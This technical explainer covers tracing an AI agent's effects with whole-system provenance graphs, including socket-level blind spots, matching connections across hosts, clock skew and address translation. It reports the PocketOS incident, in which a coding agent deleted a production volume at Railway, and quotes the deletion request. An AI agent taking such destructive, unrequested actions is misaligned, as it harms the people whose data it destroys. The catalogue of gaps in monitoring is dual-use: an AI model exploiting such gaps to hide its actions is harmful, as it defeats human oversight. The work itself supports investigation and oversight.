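# Tracing an AI agent's effects beyond its host: provenance graphs, cooperating hosts and third-party services

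## What a host provenance graph records and where it ends

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what happened to it. A provenance graph holds that record as a directed graph. On a single machine (a host), the nodes are processes (running programs), files and sockets, which are the operating-system objects that processes use to send and receive network data. The edges show which of these depended on which. Security investigators use such graphs to work out how an intruder got into a machine and what the intruder touched there. The graphs also suit AI agents, which are programs that carry out actions chosen by a language model. An agent can change many things in one short run, and its own account of what it changed may be wrong.

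An effect is any change of state that an agent's action causes. If the agent rewrites a file on its own host, that host's provenance graph records the change. But agents do much of their work by sending requests to other machines, and the host's graph records only the socket through which each request left.

### Reading a small graph

Suppose process P1 reads the file input.txt and then starts a child process, P2, which writes output.txt. The graph has four nodes and three edges:

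`output.txt → P2 → P1 → input.txt`

*The Open Provenance Model* (Moreau, Freire and colleagues, 2007) points every edge from effect to cause and names the edges in the past tense, as in output.txt *wasGeneratedBy* P2, P2 *wasTriggeredBy* P1, and P1 *used* input.txt. Some tools point their edges in the direction the data moved instead, so it helps to check the convention before reading someone else's graph.

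An ancestor query follows the arrows from a node to find everything that node depended on. From output.txt, it returns P2, P1 and input.txt. A descendant query follows the arrows in reverse to find everything that depended on the node. From input.txt, it returns P1, P2 and output.txt.

"Depended on" is weaker than it sounds. P1 may have read input.txt and passed nothing from it to its child. Moreau and colleagues chose a weak notion of dependency on purpose, because a system often has to describe components whose insides it cannot see. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a later standard from the body that standardises the web, makes the same point with a painter who mixes some paint and never puts it on the canvas. The painter used that paint and produced a painting, yet the painting does not derive from the paint. An ancestor query therefore returns candidates for influence, and somebody still has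 to show that the influence happened. (Both standards also define an "agent" node, for whoever controls an activity or bears responsibility for it. The word has no special connection with AI there.)

The four-node graph also doesn't record the order of events. If P1 had started P2 before reading input.txt, the graph would look the same, and the ancestor query would wrongly list input.txt. CamFlow, a Linux system that Pasquier, Han and colleagues described in *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* in 2017, avoids this error by adding a new node, or version, for an object each time data flows into it. P1 before the read and P1 after it are then separate nodes, P2 depends on the earlier one, and the query never reaches input.txt. Versions also prevent cycles, which would otherwise appear if P2 read back the file it had written.

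### Whole-system capture

Whole-system capture means recording such a graph for every process on a machine, from inside the operating-system kernel or just above it. Pohly, McLaughlin and colleagues (2012) describe Hi-Fi as the first system able to record everything from early kernel start-up to shutdown. Hi-Fi and CamFlow both collect data at the points where Linux checks access to files, sockets and other kernel objects. Gehani and Tariq (2012) built SPADE for computations spread over many machines. It works from above the kernel and mostly relies on each operating system's existing audit facilities.

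Pohly and colleagues motivate Hi-Fi with an invented case that shows how an investigator uses a provenance record. Alice runs a website, and a worm infects her server. She notices odd outgoing connections, finds one of them in the record and traces it back to the compromised thread in her web server. She then traces forward from that thread to the altered PHP program and everything that program did. The backward trace is an ancestor query, and the forward trace is a descendant query. Both work because every step she cares about took place on her own machine.

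It also depends on the record being complete and accurate. A missing entry can break the recorded path of a real information flow, as Pohly and colleagues point out, and a spurious one can make an uninvolved process look responsible. Systems that describe their graphs in the same terms can differ widely in what they record. On Linux, SPADE's system-wide collector leaves out individual reads and writes because Gehani and Tariq found that reporting them would noticeably slow the machine. It infers them from whether a process opened a file for reading or for writing, so an edge that looks like "P2 wrote this file" may only show that P2 opened the file for writing.

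Capture has to be running before anything goes wrong, so its overhead must be low enough that people leave it on. Pohly and colleagues measured under 3% average overhead on a workload dominated by input and output. Gehani and Tariq found that the Apache web server on Linux handled 12% fewer requests while SPADE was recording. The workloads differ, so we can't use these figures to rank the systems, but either slowdown looks acceptable for a machine that runs an agent with access to anything valuable.

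Capture at the level of the operating system treats a process as a black box, which is a particular limitation for agents. It shows what data enters and leaves the process, but not which input shaped which output. Gehani and Tariq explain that the provenance of anything a server sends over a connection therefore includes every file the server has read up to that moment. An agent process that runs for an hour and reads two hundred files will have all two hundred as ancestors of its last request, even though perhaps only one of them affected it.

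Several recent tools try to narrow this for agents. They use eBPF, a facility for running small verified programs inside the kernel.

- *AgentSight* (2025) pairs an agent's traffic with its model against the system calls that follow.
- *Agent-Warden* (2026) tracks dependencies between processes and files, and deliberately makes no attempt to infer what the prompt intended.
- Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, give each exchange with the model a label and have the kernel carry it along to the processes, files and sockets that the exchange leads to.

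These tools tie host activity more closely to the model's decisions. They still collect their evidence on the agent's own host.

### How an agent acts, and why it so often sends an HTTP request

To delete a file or place an order, a language model must emit a structured request, called a tool call, that names a tool and its arguments. Other software runs the operation and feeds the result back into the conversation. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." If the tool is a command shell, a program on the host starts a shell process, and whole-system capture records that process just as it would if a person had typed the command.

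To change something on another machine, a program has to send that machine a request. Cloud providers, code-hosting sites and many internal company services accept such requests over HTTP, the web's protocol for requests and responses. For example, a program deletes a cloud volume by sending an HTTP message to the provider's address. Here, "request" means a single call to a remote service, such as one HTTP POST. One connection can carry many requests, so the number of requests can't be determined by counting sockets.

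*AgentBound* (2025) describes two ways to run a tool server under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common open standard for connecting agents to tools. The server can run on the agent's host and exchange text with the agent through local streams, or it can run elsewhere and take calls over HTTP. Even a local server may use the network. One in *AgentBound*'s example fetches web pages, and because the socket belongs to the tool server's process, an investigator who looks only at the agent's process will miss the connection. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked about 177,000 MCP tools from public sources, both local and remote, which gives an idea of how many different tools an agent might call.

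Some tool calls leave even less of a record on the host. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the customer's application, from server tools such as web search and code execution, which run on Anthropic's infrastructure. When an agent uses a server tool, the only trace on its host is the connection to Anthropic, which every exchange with the model requires anyway.

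### An invented run and its three regions

The following example is invented, and its outside addresses come from blocks reserved for documentation. An agent runs on host A, at 10.0.0.5, as a single process. In one run it reads a file of instructions and makes three calls, each over its own connection:

1. It posts an order to an internal service on host B, at 10.0.0.9, port 8443. The service writes a row to a database on host C.
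2. It deletes a storage volume through the API of an outside cloud provider, at 203.0.113.20, port 443.
3. It opens an issue at an outside code-hosting service, at 198.51.100.7, port 443. The service sends emails to the project's members and starts an automated build.

The run touches three regions, and each offers different evidence. The first is the agent's host, A, where whole-system capture is running. The second is hosts B and C, which are cooperating hosts, meaning they record their own provenance graphs and answer queries about them. The third is the cloud provider and the code-hosting site, which are third-party services. Other organisations run them, and the investigator can't install capture on their machines or query them for provenance.

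The last two don't divide exactly by ownership. A company may own a server but never have installed capture on it, and installing it now won't produce a record of earlier runs. A cloud provider, meanwhile, could in principle share provenance with its customers. Pasquier and colleagues designed CamFlow so that a provider could build capture into the operating system beneath its customers' applications and stream the records to them. Customers would then be able to trace their own applications in the cloud, but not the provider's internal machinery for deleting volumes.

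Host A's graph of the run is small. The agent process has an arrow to the instruction file it read. The graph also has three sockets, one for each remote address. Each socket has an arrow to the process because the process sent data through it, and the process has arrows back to the sockets because it read the replies. Recording separate versions of the process keeps these arrows from forming loops. The example leaves out at least one socket that a real graph would contain, for the HTTPS connection to the model's provider (unless the model runs locally).

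A descendant query on the instruction file returns only the agent process and three sockets. It doesn't return the order, the database row the order produced, the deletion, the issue, the emails or the build. An engineer who finds the volume gone and wants to know why can't even run an ancestor query, because Host A's graph has no node for the volume.

The graph contains some dependencies that probably mean nothing. The agent read the reply to its order before it contacted the cloud provider, so an ancestor query on the second socket returns the first. The reply may have prompted the deletion, or the two tasks may have been unrelated and just come up in that order. The graph is the same in both cases because it doesn't record what happens inside the process.

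The second socket also doesn't show that the agent deleted anything. If the agent had only asked for a list of its volumes, host A would record the same process, remote address and edges. The words that distinguish the two requests are encrypted, and TLS, the encryption that HTTPS uses, normally encrypts data within the process, before it reaches the socket.

The agent's own log might contain a tool call named "delete volume", which is useful evidence but of a different kind from the host's records. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026), a system for relating agent logs to operating-system records, separates what an agent reported from what the operating system recorded. A command in the agent's log does not prove that the corresponding process ran, and a process's connection to an address does not by itself show which of the agent's actions led to it. In the invented run, a log entry and a socket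 together are strong evidence that the agent tried to delete the volume, but they do not show whether the provider accepted the request.

Evidence of the effects has to come from the other two regions. Hosts B and C have their own graphs, which an investigator can try to combine with host A's into whole-network provenance, meaning the graphs of all cooperating hosts and the flows that join them. SPADE joins graphs using network artifacts, which are nodes for a connection that both ends can construct identically without communicating. The internal service may also have logged a trace context, an identifier passed along with a request so that each service can log its part under the same identifier. For the deletion and the issue, the investigator needs a service audit log, which is a service's record of actions taken under its customers' accounts that it makes available to those customers.

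Matching any two of these records requires a join key, a value present in both, such as a request identifier. Timestamps alone are a poor substitute. Wong and Chen warn that when several agents work at once, joining records by timestamp can attribute one agent's actions to another, which they consider worse than marking the cause unknown.

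## What the host can see at the socket

In the invented run, host A's graph has one socket for the call that deleted the volume. That socket represents a series of system calls, which are requests a program makes to the kernel. How much an investigator can learn from the socket depends on which of those calls the capture tool recorded and how much of each it kept.

### One HTTPS request, call by call

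An HTTPS request over a new connection involves these calls:

| System call | What happens | What capture can record |
|---|---|---|
| `socket` | The process obtains a socket | Process, time, type of socket |
| `connect` | The kernel opens a connection to the server | Remote address and port, time, success or failure |
| `write` or `sendmsg` | The process passes encrypted bytes to the kernel | Time, number of bytes the kernel accepted |
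| `read` or `recvmsg` | The process collects encrypted bytes that have arrived | Time, number of bytes |
| `close` | The process gives up the socket | Time |

The first rounds of writes and reads carry the TLS handshake, in which the two ends agree on encryption keys. The request and reply follow. A byte count for the whole connection includes the handshake as well as the request and reply.

Few tools keep everything in the table. osquery, an open-source tool for monitoring hosts, can build its socket records from Linux Audit, the kernel's logging facility, using only `connect` and `bind` (the call that assigns a local address). Its sample record for curl, a command-line program that makes web requests, has the time, the process number, the program's path, the remote address and port, and a success flag. It has no byte counts, and its local address is blank, which makes it harder to match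 the two ends of a connection. Elastic's *System socket dataset* adds byte and packet counters. *eAudit*, by Sekar, Kimm and Aich, logs 80 system calls with all their arguments except the data that passes through reads and writes. CamFlow, by Pasquier and colleagues, records each packet's addresses, ports, sequence number and payload length, and optionally the payload. *Agent-Warden* covers only processes and regular files, so its graph of the invented run would have no sockets.

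The success flag can be misleading. Programs that handle many connections at once often call `connect` without waiting for it to finish. The call then returns an "in progress" error even if the connection goes through a moment later, so a tool that checks only the return value may log a failure. For writes, a send that returns no error doesn't show that the data arrived, according to the Linux manual page *send(2)*.

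The table has no row for the HTTP method, the path, the body or the account used for the request. Some tools log a user ID, but it identifies a user on host A, not an account at the provider. None of the calls' return values show whether the service carried out the request.

### A read and a deletion side by side

The invented deletion has a real counterpart. In spring 2026 a coding agent deleted a production volume belonging to PocketOS, a software company, at its cloud provider, Railway. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. On Railway's blog, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, printed the command it ran. The agent used curl to send a POST with this body:

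`{"query":"mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: \"3d2c42fb-...\") }"}`

The body is in GraphQL, a language in which the client writes out the operation it wants. A mutation changes data, while a query only reads it. Railway's *Public API* includes an example of a harmless query, which fetches the name and identifier of a workspace (the unit that holds a team's projects). Cut down to fetch only the name, and written in GraphQL's shorthand, it becomes:

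`{"query":"{ workspace(workspaceId: \"...\") { name } }"}`

If both identifiers are 36 characters long, each body is 89 bytes. Suppose the agent on host A sends both bodies to a provider with the same API, over separate connections but with the same headers and access token.

| | Reading the name | Deleting the volume | In the socket record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Agent on host A | Agent on host A | Yes |
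| Remote address and port | 203.0.113.20, 443 | 203.0.113.20, 443 | Yes |
| Connection | Succeeded | Succeeded | Yes |
| Bytes sent | Same total | Same total | Yes, in some tools |
| HTTP method and path | POST, same path | POST, same path | No |
| Operation | `workspace` | `volumeDelete` | No |
| Effect at the provider | None | Volume deleted | No |

The times would differ, and the number of bytes received probably would too, since a workspace's name is longer than the word "true". But the byte count is a weak clue, because the reply also carries headers that vary in length, such as the one giving the number of requests the customer has left in the current period.

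The host couldn't identify the operation from the method and path either, because Railway's API takes every operation at a single path. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* covers listing, inspecting and deleting volumes, which all use that path. The host also couldn't tell from the HTTP status code whether the operation succeeded. When Railway denies an operation for lack of authorization, it still returns 200, the usual code for success, and reports the denial only in the body of the reply.

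In the PocketOS case, however, the host could have recorded the request, because the agent started curl as a new process and put the body on its command line. osquery keeps command lines in its process records, and Sekar and colleagues log the arguments of `execve`, the call that starts a program. Either method would have recorded `volumeDelete`, the volume's identifier and the access token, and the token is a good reason to guard such logs. An investigator can't count on finding the request this way, because an agent that sends it from its own process, as in the invented run, leaves no command line to read.

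The graph may also help identify the account the agent used. The PocketOS agent found its token in a file on the user's machine, and whole-system capture would have recorded that the agent read that file. An investigator could then find out whose token the file held. But if an agent has read several files containing credentials, it could have used any of those credentials.

### What hides the request

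The record lacks the request's method, path and body because the process encrypts them before they reach the socket. Turning on CamFlow's payload capture would add only the encrypted bytes. Reading the text requires collecting it inside the process, before encryption or after decryption. TLS still exposes lengths and timing, and usually the server's name, because most clients send that name unencrypted at the start of the handshake.

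A log of connections doesn't show how many requests the agent made, because one connection can carry several. HTTP/1.1, an older version of HTTP that much software still uses, keeps a connection open after a reply by default so that the next request can skip the handshake. If the agent lists its volumes at 10:00:00 and deletes one at 10:00:40 over the same connection, the host records one `connect`, at 10:00:00, and a tool that logs only connections has no entry at the time of the deletion. A tool that logs every read and write can be used to count the requests roughly, because each request on an HTTP/1.1 connection normally produces a burst of writes followed by a burst of reads. SPADE's system-wide collector on Linux leaves out individual reads and writes, so its graphs can't be used to estimate the number of requests this way.

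HTTP/2 traffic may have no turns to count, because the protocol splits each request and reply into frames and mixes frames from different streams on one connection. An agent might send five requests at once and get the replies back in interleaved pieces, in the order the server has them ready. Each frame carries the number of the stream it belongs to, but TLS encrypts that number, so the investigator has a byte count for the connection but can't reliably divide it among the requests.

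The remote address may not identify the service. Many services sit behind content delivery networks or cloud load balancers, which accept connections for many customers at the same addresses. Services also change addresses, so an address that belongs to one company today may have belonged to another on the day of the run. To recover the name, an investigator needs the host's name lookups from that time or the server name from the TLS handshake. Both are in the data passed through reads and writes, the one thing Sekar and colleagues leave out. Even the server name doesn't reveal the account, since every customer of an API like Railway's sends requests to the same name and the token determines whose resources they affect.

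When a local tool server or a proxy (a program that forwards requests) opens the outside socket, the agent's own socket has 127.0.0.1, the host's address for itself, as its remote address. If the two programs communicate through a pipe, the agent may have no network socket for the call. The graph can still connect the agent to the outside socket through the other program if the capture tool recorded the local link. By default, osquery leaves out Unix domain sockets, a common kind of local link, because so many routine actions use them, but the operator can turn them on. If several agents share a single-process proxy, an ancestor query on an outside socket can return all of them.

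When outside connections go through a proxy on another machine, the sockets on host A show the proxy's address for all of them, whether the request went to the cloud provider or the code-hosting site.

When the model's provider runs a tool, no program on host A opens a socket to the tool's destination. The only sign of the tool in the host's network traffic may be a difference in the timing and byte counts of the agent's connection to the model. Similarly, host A can't see the work that a remote MCP server does. Wong and Chen note that local records can show the call and the connection, but that identifying the processes at the other end requires telemetry from the provider. The absence of a socket to a website therefore doesn't show that the agent's tools didn't contact it. The agent's log may be the only local record that names the tool.

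### Gaps that better capture would close

Encryption, multiplexing and provider-run tools would limit even a flawless recorder at the socket. Real recorders also miss events that they could have captured.

Some capture systems miss events when a machine is busy. Sekar and colleagues ran several of them on a benchmark that imitates a mail server. At full speed, CamFlow lost about 66% of the file creations and deletions they counted, and ProvBPF, another research system, lost about 98%. Sysdig, a widely used monitoring tool, captured everything only after they had slowed the benchmark roughly threefold. Linux Audit lost nothing, but it slowed the benchmark about eightfold. The CamFlow and ProvBPF percentages are for file operations on a small laptop processor, so they don't carry over to an agent's connections. An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, so heavy load is more likely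 to come from programs it starts, such as a large software build. The capture system could miss a connection opened during that build.

Other gaps arise because capture started too late. In *Minding the Gap*, Kimm, Mishra and Sekar examined a public provenance dataset from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that was collected with Linux Audit. They found that the data referred to 158,850 files, 11,600 processes and some network endpoints without identifying them. A record of a read or write gives only a descriptor, the number a process uses for an open file or socket. The path or address is in the earlier record made when the file or connection was opened. If an agent connects to a service before capture begins and keeps the connection open, its later requests appear as writes to a socket whose address is unknown.

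The same data recorded pipes less well. About 2.56 million of them had no recorded reads or writes, partly because the collector had lost track of which descriptor belonged to which pipe. A local MCP server often exchanges text with its agent through pipes, so a fault like this would break the recorded path from the agent to the server's outside connection.

Then there are tools that take periodic snapshots of the processes and sockets on a machine. They miss anything that begins and ends between two snapshots. ExecWeave's portable collector works this way, and Wong and Chen measured what it missed. In each trial, a test program started a child process and opened a real TCP connection to a server on the same machine, holding both for a set time. A separate log recorded what had actually happened, for comparison with the collector's output. They tried eight durations from 5 to 1,000 milliseconds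 and six snapshot intervals from 20 (the shortest that ExecWeave allows) to 500 milliseconds. Each combination had 30 trials, with the starting moment varied. These are some of the results:

| Set duration | Snapshot interval | Processes detected | Connections detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 20 ms | 18 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| 5 ms | 500 ms | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 25 ms | 50 ms | 17 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
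| 50 ms | 100 ms | 21 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| 250 ms | 500 ms | 13 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 500 ms | 500 ms | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

A snapshot catches a connection only if it is taken while the connection is open, so the detection rate should be roughly the connection's lifetime divided by the interval between snapshots. For a 250-millisecond connection and a 500-millisecond interval, that predicts about half, and the collector caught 13 of 30. The rates are imprecise because there were so few trials. For the 18 of 30 in the top row, the 95% confidence interval is 42% to 75%.

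The test connections never left the machine, so we can't tell from them how long an agent's real calls last. But a single API call over a new connection can easily finish within a few hundred milliseconds, and a collector that samples twice a second would miss many of those. A reused connection stays open longer and is easier to catch, but one recorded connection may then represent many requests. The snapshot method also slowed the three workloads in these tests, lengthening the typical run by between 62% and 409%.

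ExecWeave also has a Linux collector based on strace, a tool that intercepts system calls as a process makes them. It attributes each supported file or network call to the process that made it, however short the connection, and separates successful connections from failed or pending ones. ExecWeave's evidence grades rank recorded system calls above snapshots for this reason. The collector still misses calls it doesn't support and processes outside the family it is tracing. Wong and Chen ran the blind-window experiment only on the snapshot collector, so they report no detection rate for strace, but strace has no sampling interval in which to miss a connection. Elastic makes the same argument for its own dataset, which hooks into the kernel's network code instead of polling.

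### A complete record of an unknown effect

If strace follows the agent on host A through the volume deletion and misses nothing, the investigator has the address, the successful connection, every write and read with its byte count, and the close. All of this fits the harmless 89-byte read equally well, so it doesn't show whether the agent deleted the volume. A more thorough recorder of system calls wouldn't help, because strace has already recorded every call.

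The text of the request would reveal much more, because it shows what the agent asked for, but the effect also depends on the provider. At the time of the PocketOS incident, Railway carried out `volumeDelete` calls immediately and gave the customer no way to undo them, though Abdelwahab reports that the company later recovered the data. In *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, Railway announced that deletions through the API would now be reversible for 48 hours, as deletions from its dashboard already were. The same request sent a couple of weeks later would therefore have had a different effect, even if nothing had changed on the sending host.

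Even the reply to a request can be misleading. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer, meirelon, called `volumeDelete` and got back `true`, but the volume was still in the list. The customer concluded that the deletion had failed and kept trying. An automated answer from Railway explained that the first attempt had worked and that the volume was waiting out its 48 hours. The customer had the request, the reply and a fresh list of volumes, but still needed Railway to explain what had happened.

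## Matching the two ends of a connection between cooperating hosts

Of the agent's three calls in the invented run, only the order went to a machine that keeps its own provenance graph. Host A's graph has a socket for a connection to 10.0.0.9, port 8443, and host B's graph has a socket for a connection host B accepted on that port. If an investigator can show that these sockets are the two ends of one connection, a query can continue from the agent on host A to the service on host B, and then to the database on host C.

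SPADE's first version could follow data between machines only when someone copied a file. When the user opened the file under a specially extended name, SPADE appended the file's provenance to its contents. On the receiving machine, SPADE extracted the provenance when a program saved the file under a similar name. This method would miss an order sent over HTTP, because that isn't a file copy. In SPADE's second version, Gehani and Tariq represented the connection as its own node, called a network artifact. Each host builds this node from connection details it already has.

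### Two hosts build the same node

A network artifact consists of the connection's start time and the IP address and TCP or UDP port at each end. A port is a number that distinguishes connections at the same address. Host B's service uses port 8443 for all its clients, while host A's kernel picked port 51514 for this connection alone.

| | Host A | Host B |
|---|---|---|
| System call | `connect` | `accept` |
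| Time on the host's clock | 14:03:07.412 | 14:03:07.413 |
| Local end | 10.0.0.5:51514 | 10.0.0.9:8443 |
| Remote end | 10.0.0.9:8443 | 10.0.0.5:51514 |
| Network artifact | 14:03:07, 10.0.0.5:51514, 10.0.0.9:8443 | 14:03:07, 10.0.0.5:51514, 10.0.0.9:8443 |

The bottom row agrees only because the example follows two rules that Gehani and Tariq don't state. It puts the end that opened the connection first, and it drops fractions of a second. The order matters because each host labels the addresses from its own side. In a web server graph that Gehani and Tariq have used to illustrate SPADE, each connection has a `local_ip` of 192.168.1.3 and a `remote_ip` for the client, such as 192.168.1.18. The client's machine would record the same addresses with the labels swapped. A system that compared the nodes label by label, or identified each node by a hash of its labels and values, would treat the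 two nodes as different connections.

Ahmad, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Discrepancy Detection in Whole Network Provenance*, work with the combined graph that results from such matches. Its formal definition starts from G_i, the provenance graph on host i. The flow between hosts i and j is a pair of equal network artifacts, one from each host:

`F_ij = (n_i, n_j), where n_i ∈ G_i, n_j ∈ G_j, i ≠ j and n_i = n_j`

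Whole-network provenance is then the union of all the host graphs and all the flows:

`G_network = (⋃ G_i) ∪ (⋃ F_ij)`

Two hosts can share many connections, so in practice F_ij must represent every matching pair. The equality n_i = n_j means the two nodes have the same contents, although each graph keeps its own copy. SPADE gives each node a storage identifier that is unique only within its host, so a query across several hosts must also name the host.

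In the invented run, suppose the database on host C listens at 10.0.0.12, port 5432. There is one flow between A and B and another between B and C. There is none between A and C, because the agent never contacted the database itself. An ancestor query that starts at the database's data file now returns this path:

`data file (C) → database (C) → B–C connection → service (B) → A–B connection → agent (A) → instruction file (A)`

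(Host C's graph has no node for the row that the order produced, because the kernel handles whole files and knows nothing of rows.)

Host A's graph couldn't supply this path, but the path still shows only possible influence. Services usually keep a database connection open, so the B–C connection may date from 08:00:02, when the service started. The artifacts match as long as both hosts were recording when it opened, but everything the service has read since then is an ancestor of the data file, including orders from other clients. To separate the agent's order from theirs, the investigator needs evidence from inside the service, such as a trace context.

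Host B's reply to the order also carried data back to host A. An ancestor query on the cloud provider's socket used to stop at host A's end of the connection between the two hosts. With the graphs joined, the query continues into host B and returns everything the service had read before it replied. Joining graphs therefore gives the investigator longer paths, but also many more candidates to rule out.

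### Getting both addresses into the record

Matching is easy once each host has all four addresses and ports. In 2012 most of SPADE's collectors didn't have them. Linux Audit's records of `connect` and `accept` give only the remote end, as Gehani and Tariq found. A program that calls `connect` passes in the address it wants to reach, and the kernel chooses the local port, so the port doesn't appear among the call's arguments. For the order, Linux Audit would record:

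- on host A, a `connect` to 10.0.0.9:8443;
- on host B, an `accept` from 10.0.0.5:51514.

These records have no address or port in common. The investigator can fill in some of what is missing by looking up each host's own IP address and taking port 8443 from host B's earlier `bind` call. But nothing on host A's side gives port 51514. osquery's sample record has the same gap, showing the local port as 0.

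The investigator can match the two records without the port if host A opened only one connection to the service at about that time. If the agent opened five in the same second, there are 120 ways to pair the five records on host A with the five on host B. The timestamps may narrow this down, but parallel calls can easily arrive in a different order than they left.

Gehani and Tariq worked around the problem with lsof, a utility that lists open files and connections. A separate SPADE component ran it repeatedly and turned each connection in its output into a network artifact. On the Macs of the time, this component was also needed because the operating system's audit records contained invalid IP addresses. SPADE could report a connection this way within a second of its start, but Gehani and Tariq warned that it would probably miss short ones.

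Matching records from two hosts makes that weakness worse, because both hosts have to record the connection. Suppose each host polls once a second and a connection lasts 200 milliseconds. Each host has about a 20% chance of recording it. If they poll independently, the chance that both record it is 20% of 20%, or 4%. The same arithmetic applies to any recorder that misses connections at random. Two hosts that each record 95% of the connections between them will have both ends of only about 90%.

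Polling also adds uncertainty to the start time, which is part of the key. Each run of lsof lists the connections that exist at that moment, but not when they began. Two hosts that poll once a second can first record the same connection almost a second apart.

In *TRACE*, Irshad, Ciocarlie and colleagues (2021) describe a system built on SPADE for tracking intruders across an organisation's machines. They kept the 2012 method for constructing network artifacts but changed how SPADE collects the data for them. They wrote a kernel module, netio, that hooks eight network calls, including `connect` and `accept`, and adds the local address and port to the Linux Audit stream. They also used iptables, Linux's tool for packet-filtering rules, to generate audit records of network traffic.

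With netio, SPADE no longer has to catch a connection while it is open, but every cooperating host needs a kernel module. Gehani and Tariq had tried to avoid this because someone has to adapt such code to each new version of the operating system. An eBPF program can now read both ends of a connection from the kernel's own data structures, so a tool written today may not need a module. It is worth testing any tool by making one known connection between the two hosts and checking that the artifacts are equal. The test also shows how the installed version treats the time and whether anything on the route rewrites addresses.

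### What the TRACE exercises tested

TRACE went through five exercises over four years in which a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, broke into monitored machines. Other teams tried to detect the attacks from TRACE's data. Irshad and colleagues report that TRACE had enough evidence to detect over 80% of the attack stages. That figure counts events such as downloads, program launches and data theft, nearly all of which a single host's graph can show, so it doesn't measure how often connections were matched correctly.

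Azazel, an attack in the fourth exercise, is close to the case of the agent's order. The red team logged in to one monitored host with stolen credentials and went on from there to a second. TRACE recorded the attacker's reconnaissance on the second host, but its data lacked the connection between the two hosts. Irshad and colleagues don't explain why. They had already introduced netio, the fix for missing local addresses, before the third exercise.

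The data also lacked the connection through which the attack began in at least four of the eight attacks in the fourth exercise, and three of the four in the third. A join key can't match a connection that a graph doesn't contain. The exercises therefore give some reason to doubt that both ends of a connection will be recorded, and they don't test how accurate the matching is.

### Clocks that disagree

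Even with perfect clocks, two hosts would record slightly different start times for the same connection. Host A logs when its program called `connect`, and host B logs when its service accepted the connection, which comes later. The gap may be a millisecond on an idle local network, but on a busy server a connection can wait in a queue for 150 milliseconds before the service accepts it.

Rounding to whole seconds removes most of these gaps. It fails when a new second starts between the two recorded times. For gaps under a second, the probability of this equals the length of the gap in seconds, so a 1-millisecond gap prevents about 0.1% of matches and a 150-millisecond gap prevents 15%.

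Clock error can be much larger. A computer's clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million, which is ordinary for a quartz oscillator, gains 1.7 seconds a day if nothing corrects it. Suppose host B's clock is 1.8 seconds ahead. The two hosts then build these artifacts for the order:

- host A: `14:03:07, 10.0.0.5:51514, 10.0.0.9:8443`
- host B: `14:03:09, 10.0.0.5:51514, 10.0.0.9:8443`

Each graph now has an unmatched network artifact. A descendant query from the agent stops at host A's artifact, as it would if host B had kept no graph. Clock error shows up as unmatched artifacts on the two hosts that agree in every address and port but differ in time by a steady amount.

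The investigator can also use that steady amount to correct the times. Suppose connections from A to B appear 1.801 seconds later in B's records than in A's, while connections from B to A appear 1.799 seconds earlier in A's records than in B's. If the delay is the same in both directions, the clock difference is half the sum of those figures, 1.800 seconds, and the delay is half their difference, 1 millisecond. The Network Time Protocol, which most computers use to set their clocks, uses much the same calculation. The investigator subtracts 1.800 seconds from host B's times and then accepts pairs whose times differ by no more than a small tolerance, such as 200 milliseconds.

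This loses part of the network artifact's advantage. The hosts still record independently, but somebody has to compare their records before the nodes will match. It also assumes that the clock difference stays constant. If host B corrected its clock partway through the run, there are two differences to estimate, one before the correction and one after.

A wrong clock can also cause errors after the join. If host B's clock is 1.8 seconds slow, its graph shows the service reading the order before the agent sent it. A query that excludes paths going backwards in time would then miss a real dependency.

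### Ports that come round again

The kernel can give port 51514 to another connection once this one has closed. By default Linux has 28,232 local ports to choose from, so a program that makes 100 new connections a second to one service could use them all in under five minutes. A port may be reused sooner than that, because Linux doesn't assign them in strict rotation.

SPADE includes the start time in the artifact partly because every connection that used the same four values would otherwise become a single node. But the time distinguishes these connections only if the hosts' clocks are right. If host A connects to the service from port 51514 at 14:03:07 and again at 14:04:41, and host B's clock is 94 seconds ahead, B records the first connection at the time A records for the second.

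| | Time on host A | Time on host B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier connection | 14:03:07 | 14:04:41 |
| Later connection | 14:04:41 | 14:06:15 |

Host A's later connection now has the same artifact as host B's record of the earlier one, so the graphs join and whatever the service did with the earlier request looks like a consequence of the later one. A clock error that large is unusual on a well-run server. It seems more plausible on a virtual machine that has just resumed from a saved snapshot, where the clock can be minutes or days behind until something corrects it. This matters for people who run agents in disposable virtual machines.

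A false join is harder to notice than a missing one, because the graph looks complete. In this example, two unmatched artifacts reveal it, host A's at 14:03:07 and host B's at 14:06:15. They have the same addresses and ports, which should prompt the investigator to work out the clock difference from other connections and match everything again.

The connection's duration is another check, since a constant clock error doesn't change it. If host A recorded a connection lasting 0.3 seconds and host B recorded one lasting 42 seconds, the two records probably don't describe the same connection. Byte counts can also be compared if both tools record them. On a TCP connection that closed normally, the number of bytes the agent wrote to its socket should equal the number the service read from its own. This also holds under TLS, because both figures count the encrypted bytes.

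### Addresses that change on the way

Many networks have a gateway that replaces the sender's address and port with its own, a practice called network address translation. Suppose there is one between hosts A and B, and it rewrites 10.0.0.5:51514 to 192.0.2.44:40022. With perfect clocks, the artifacts are now:

- host A: `14:03:07, 10.0.0.5:51514, 10.0.0.9:8443`
- host B: `14:03:07, 192.0.2.44:40022, 10.0.0.9:8443`

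Both hosts' records are correct. Host B's graph shows a connection from 192.0.2.44, but if nobody recognises that address as the gateway's, the order seems to have come from a machine outside the cooperating hosts. The leftover artifacts match in time and in the service's address and port, but differ in the client.

The missing link is in the gateway's memory. A Linux gateway keeps a table of the connections it is handling, and the kernel's *Family conntrack netlink specification* lists two sets of addresses for each entry, one for the original direction and one for replies. For the order they would be:

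- original: `10.0.0.5:51514 → 10.0.0.9:8443`
- reply: `10.0.0.9:8443 → 192.0.2.44:40022`

The original direction in the gateway's entry matches host A's artifact, and the reply direction, with source and destination swapped, matches host B's. The entry therefore joins the two hosts' provenance graphs, even if the gateway keeps none of its own.

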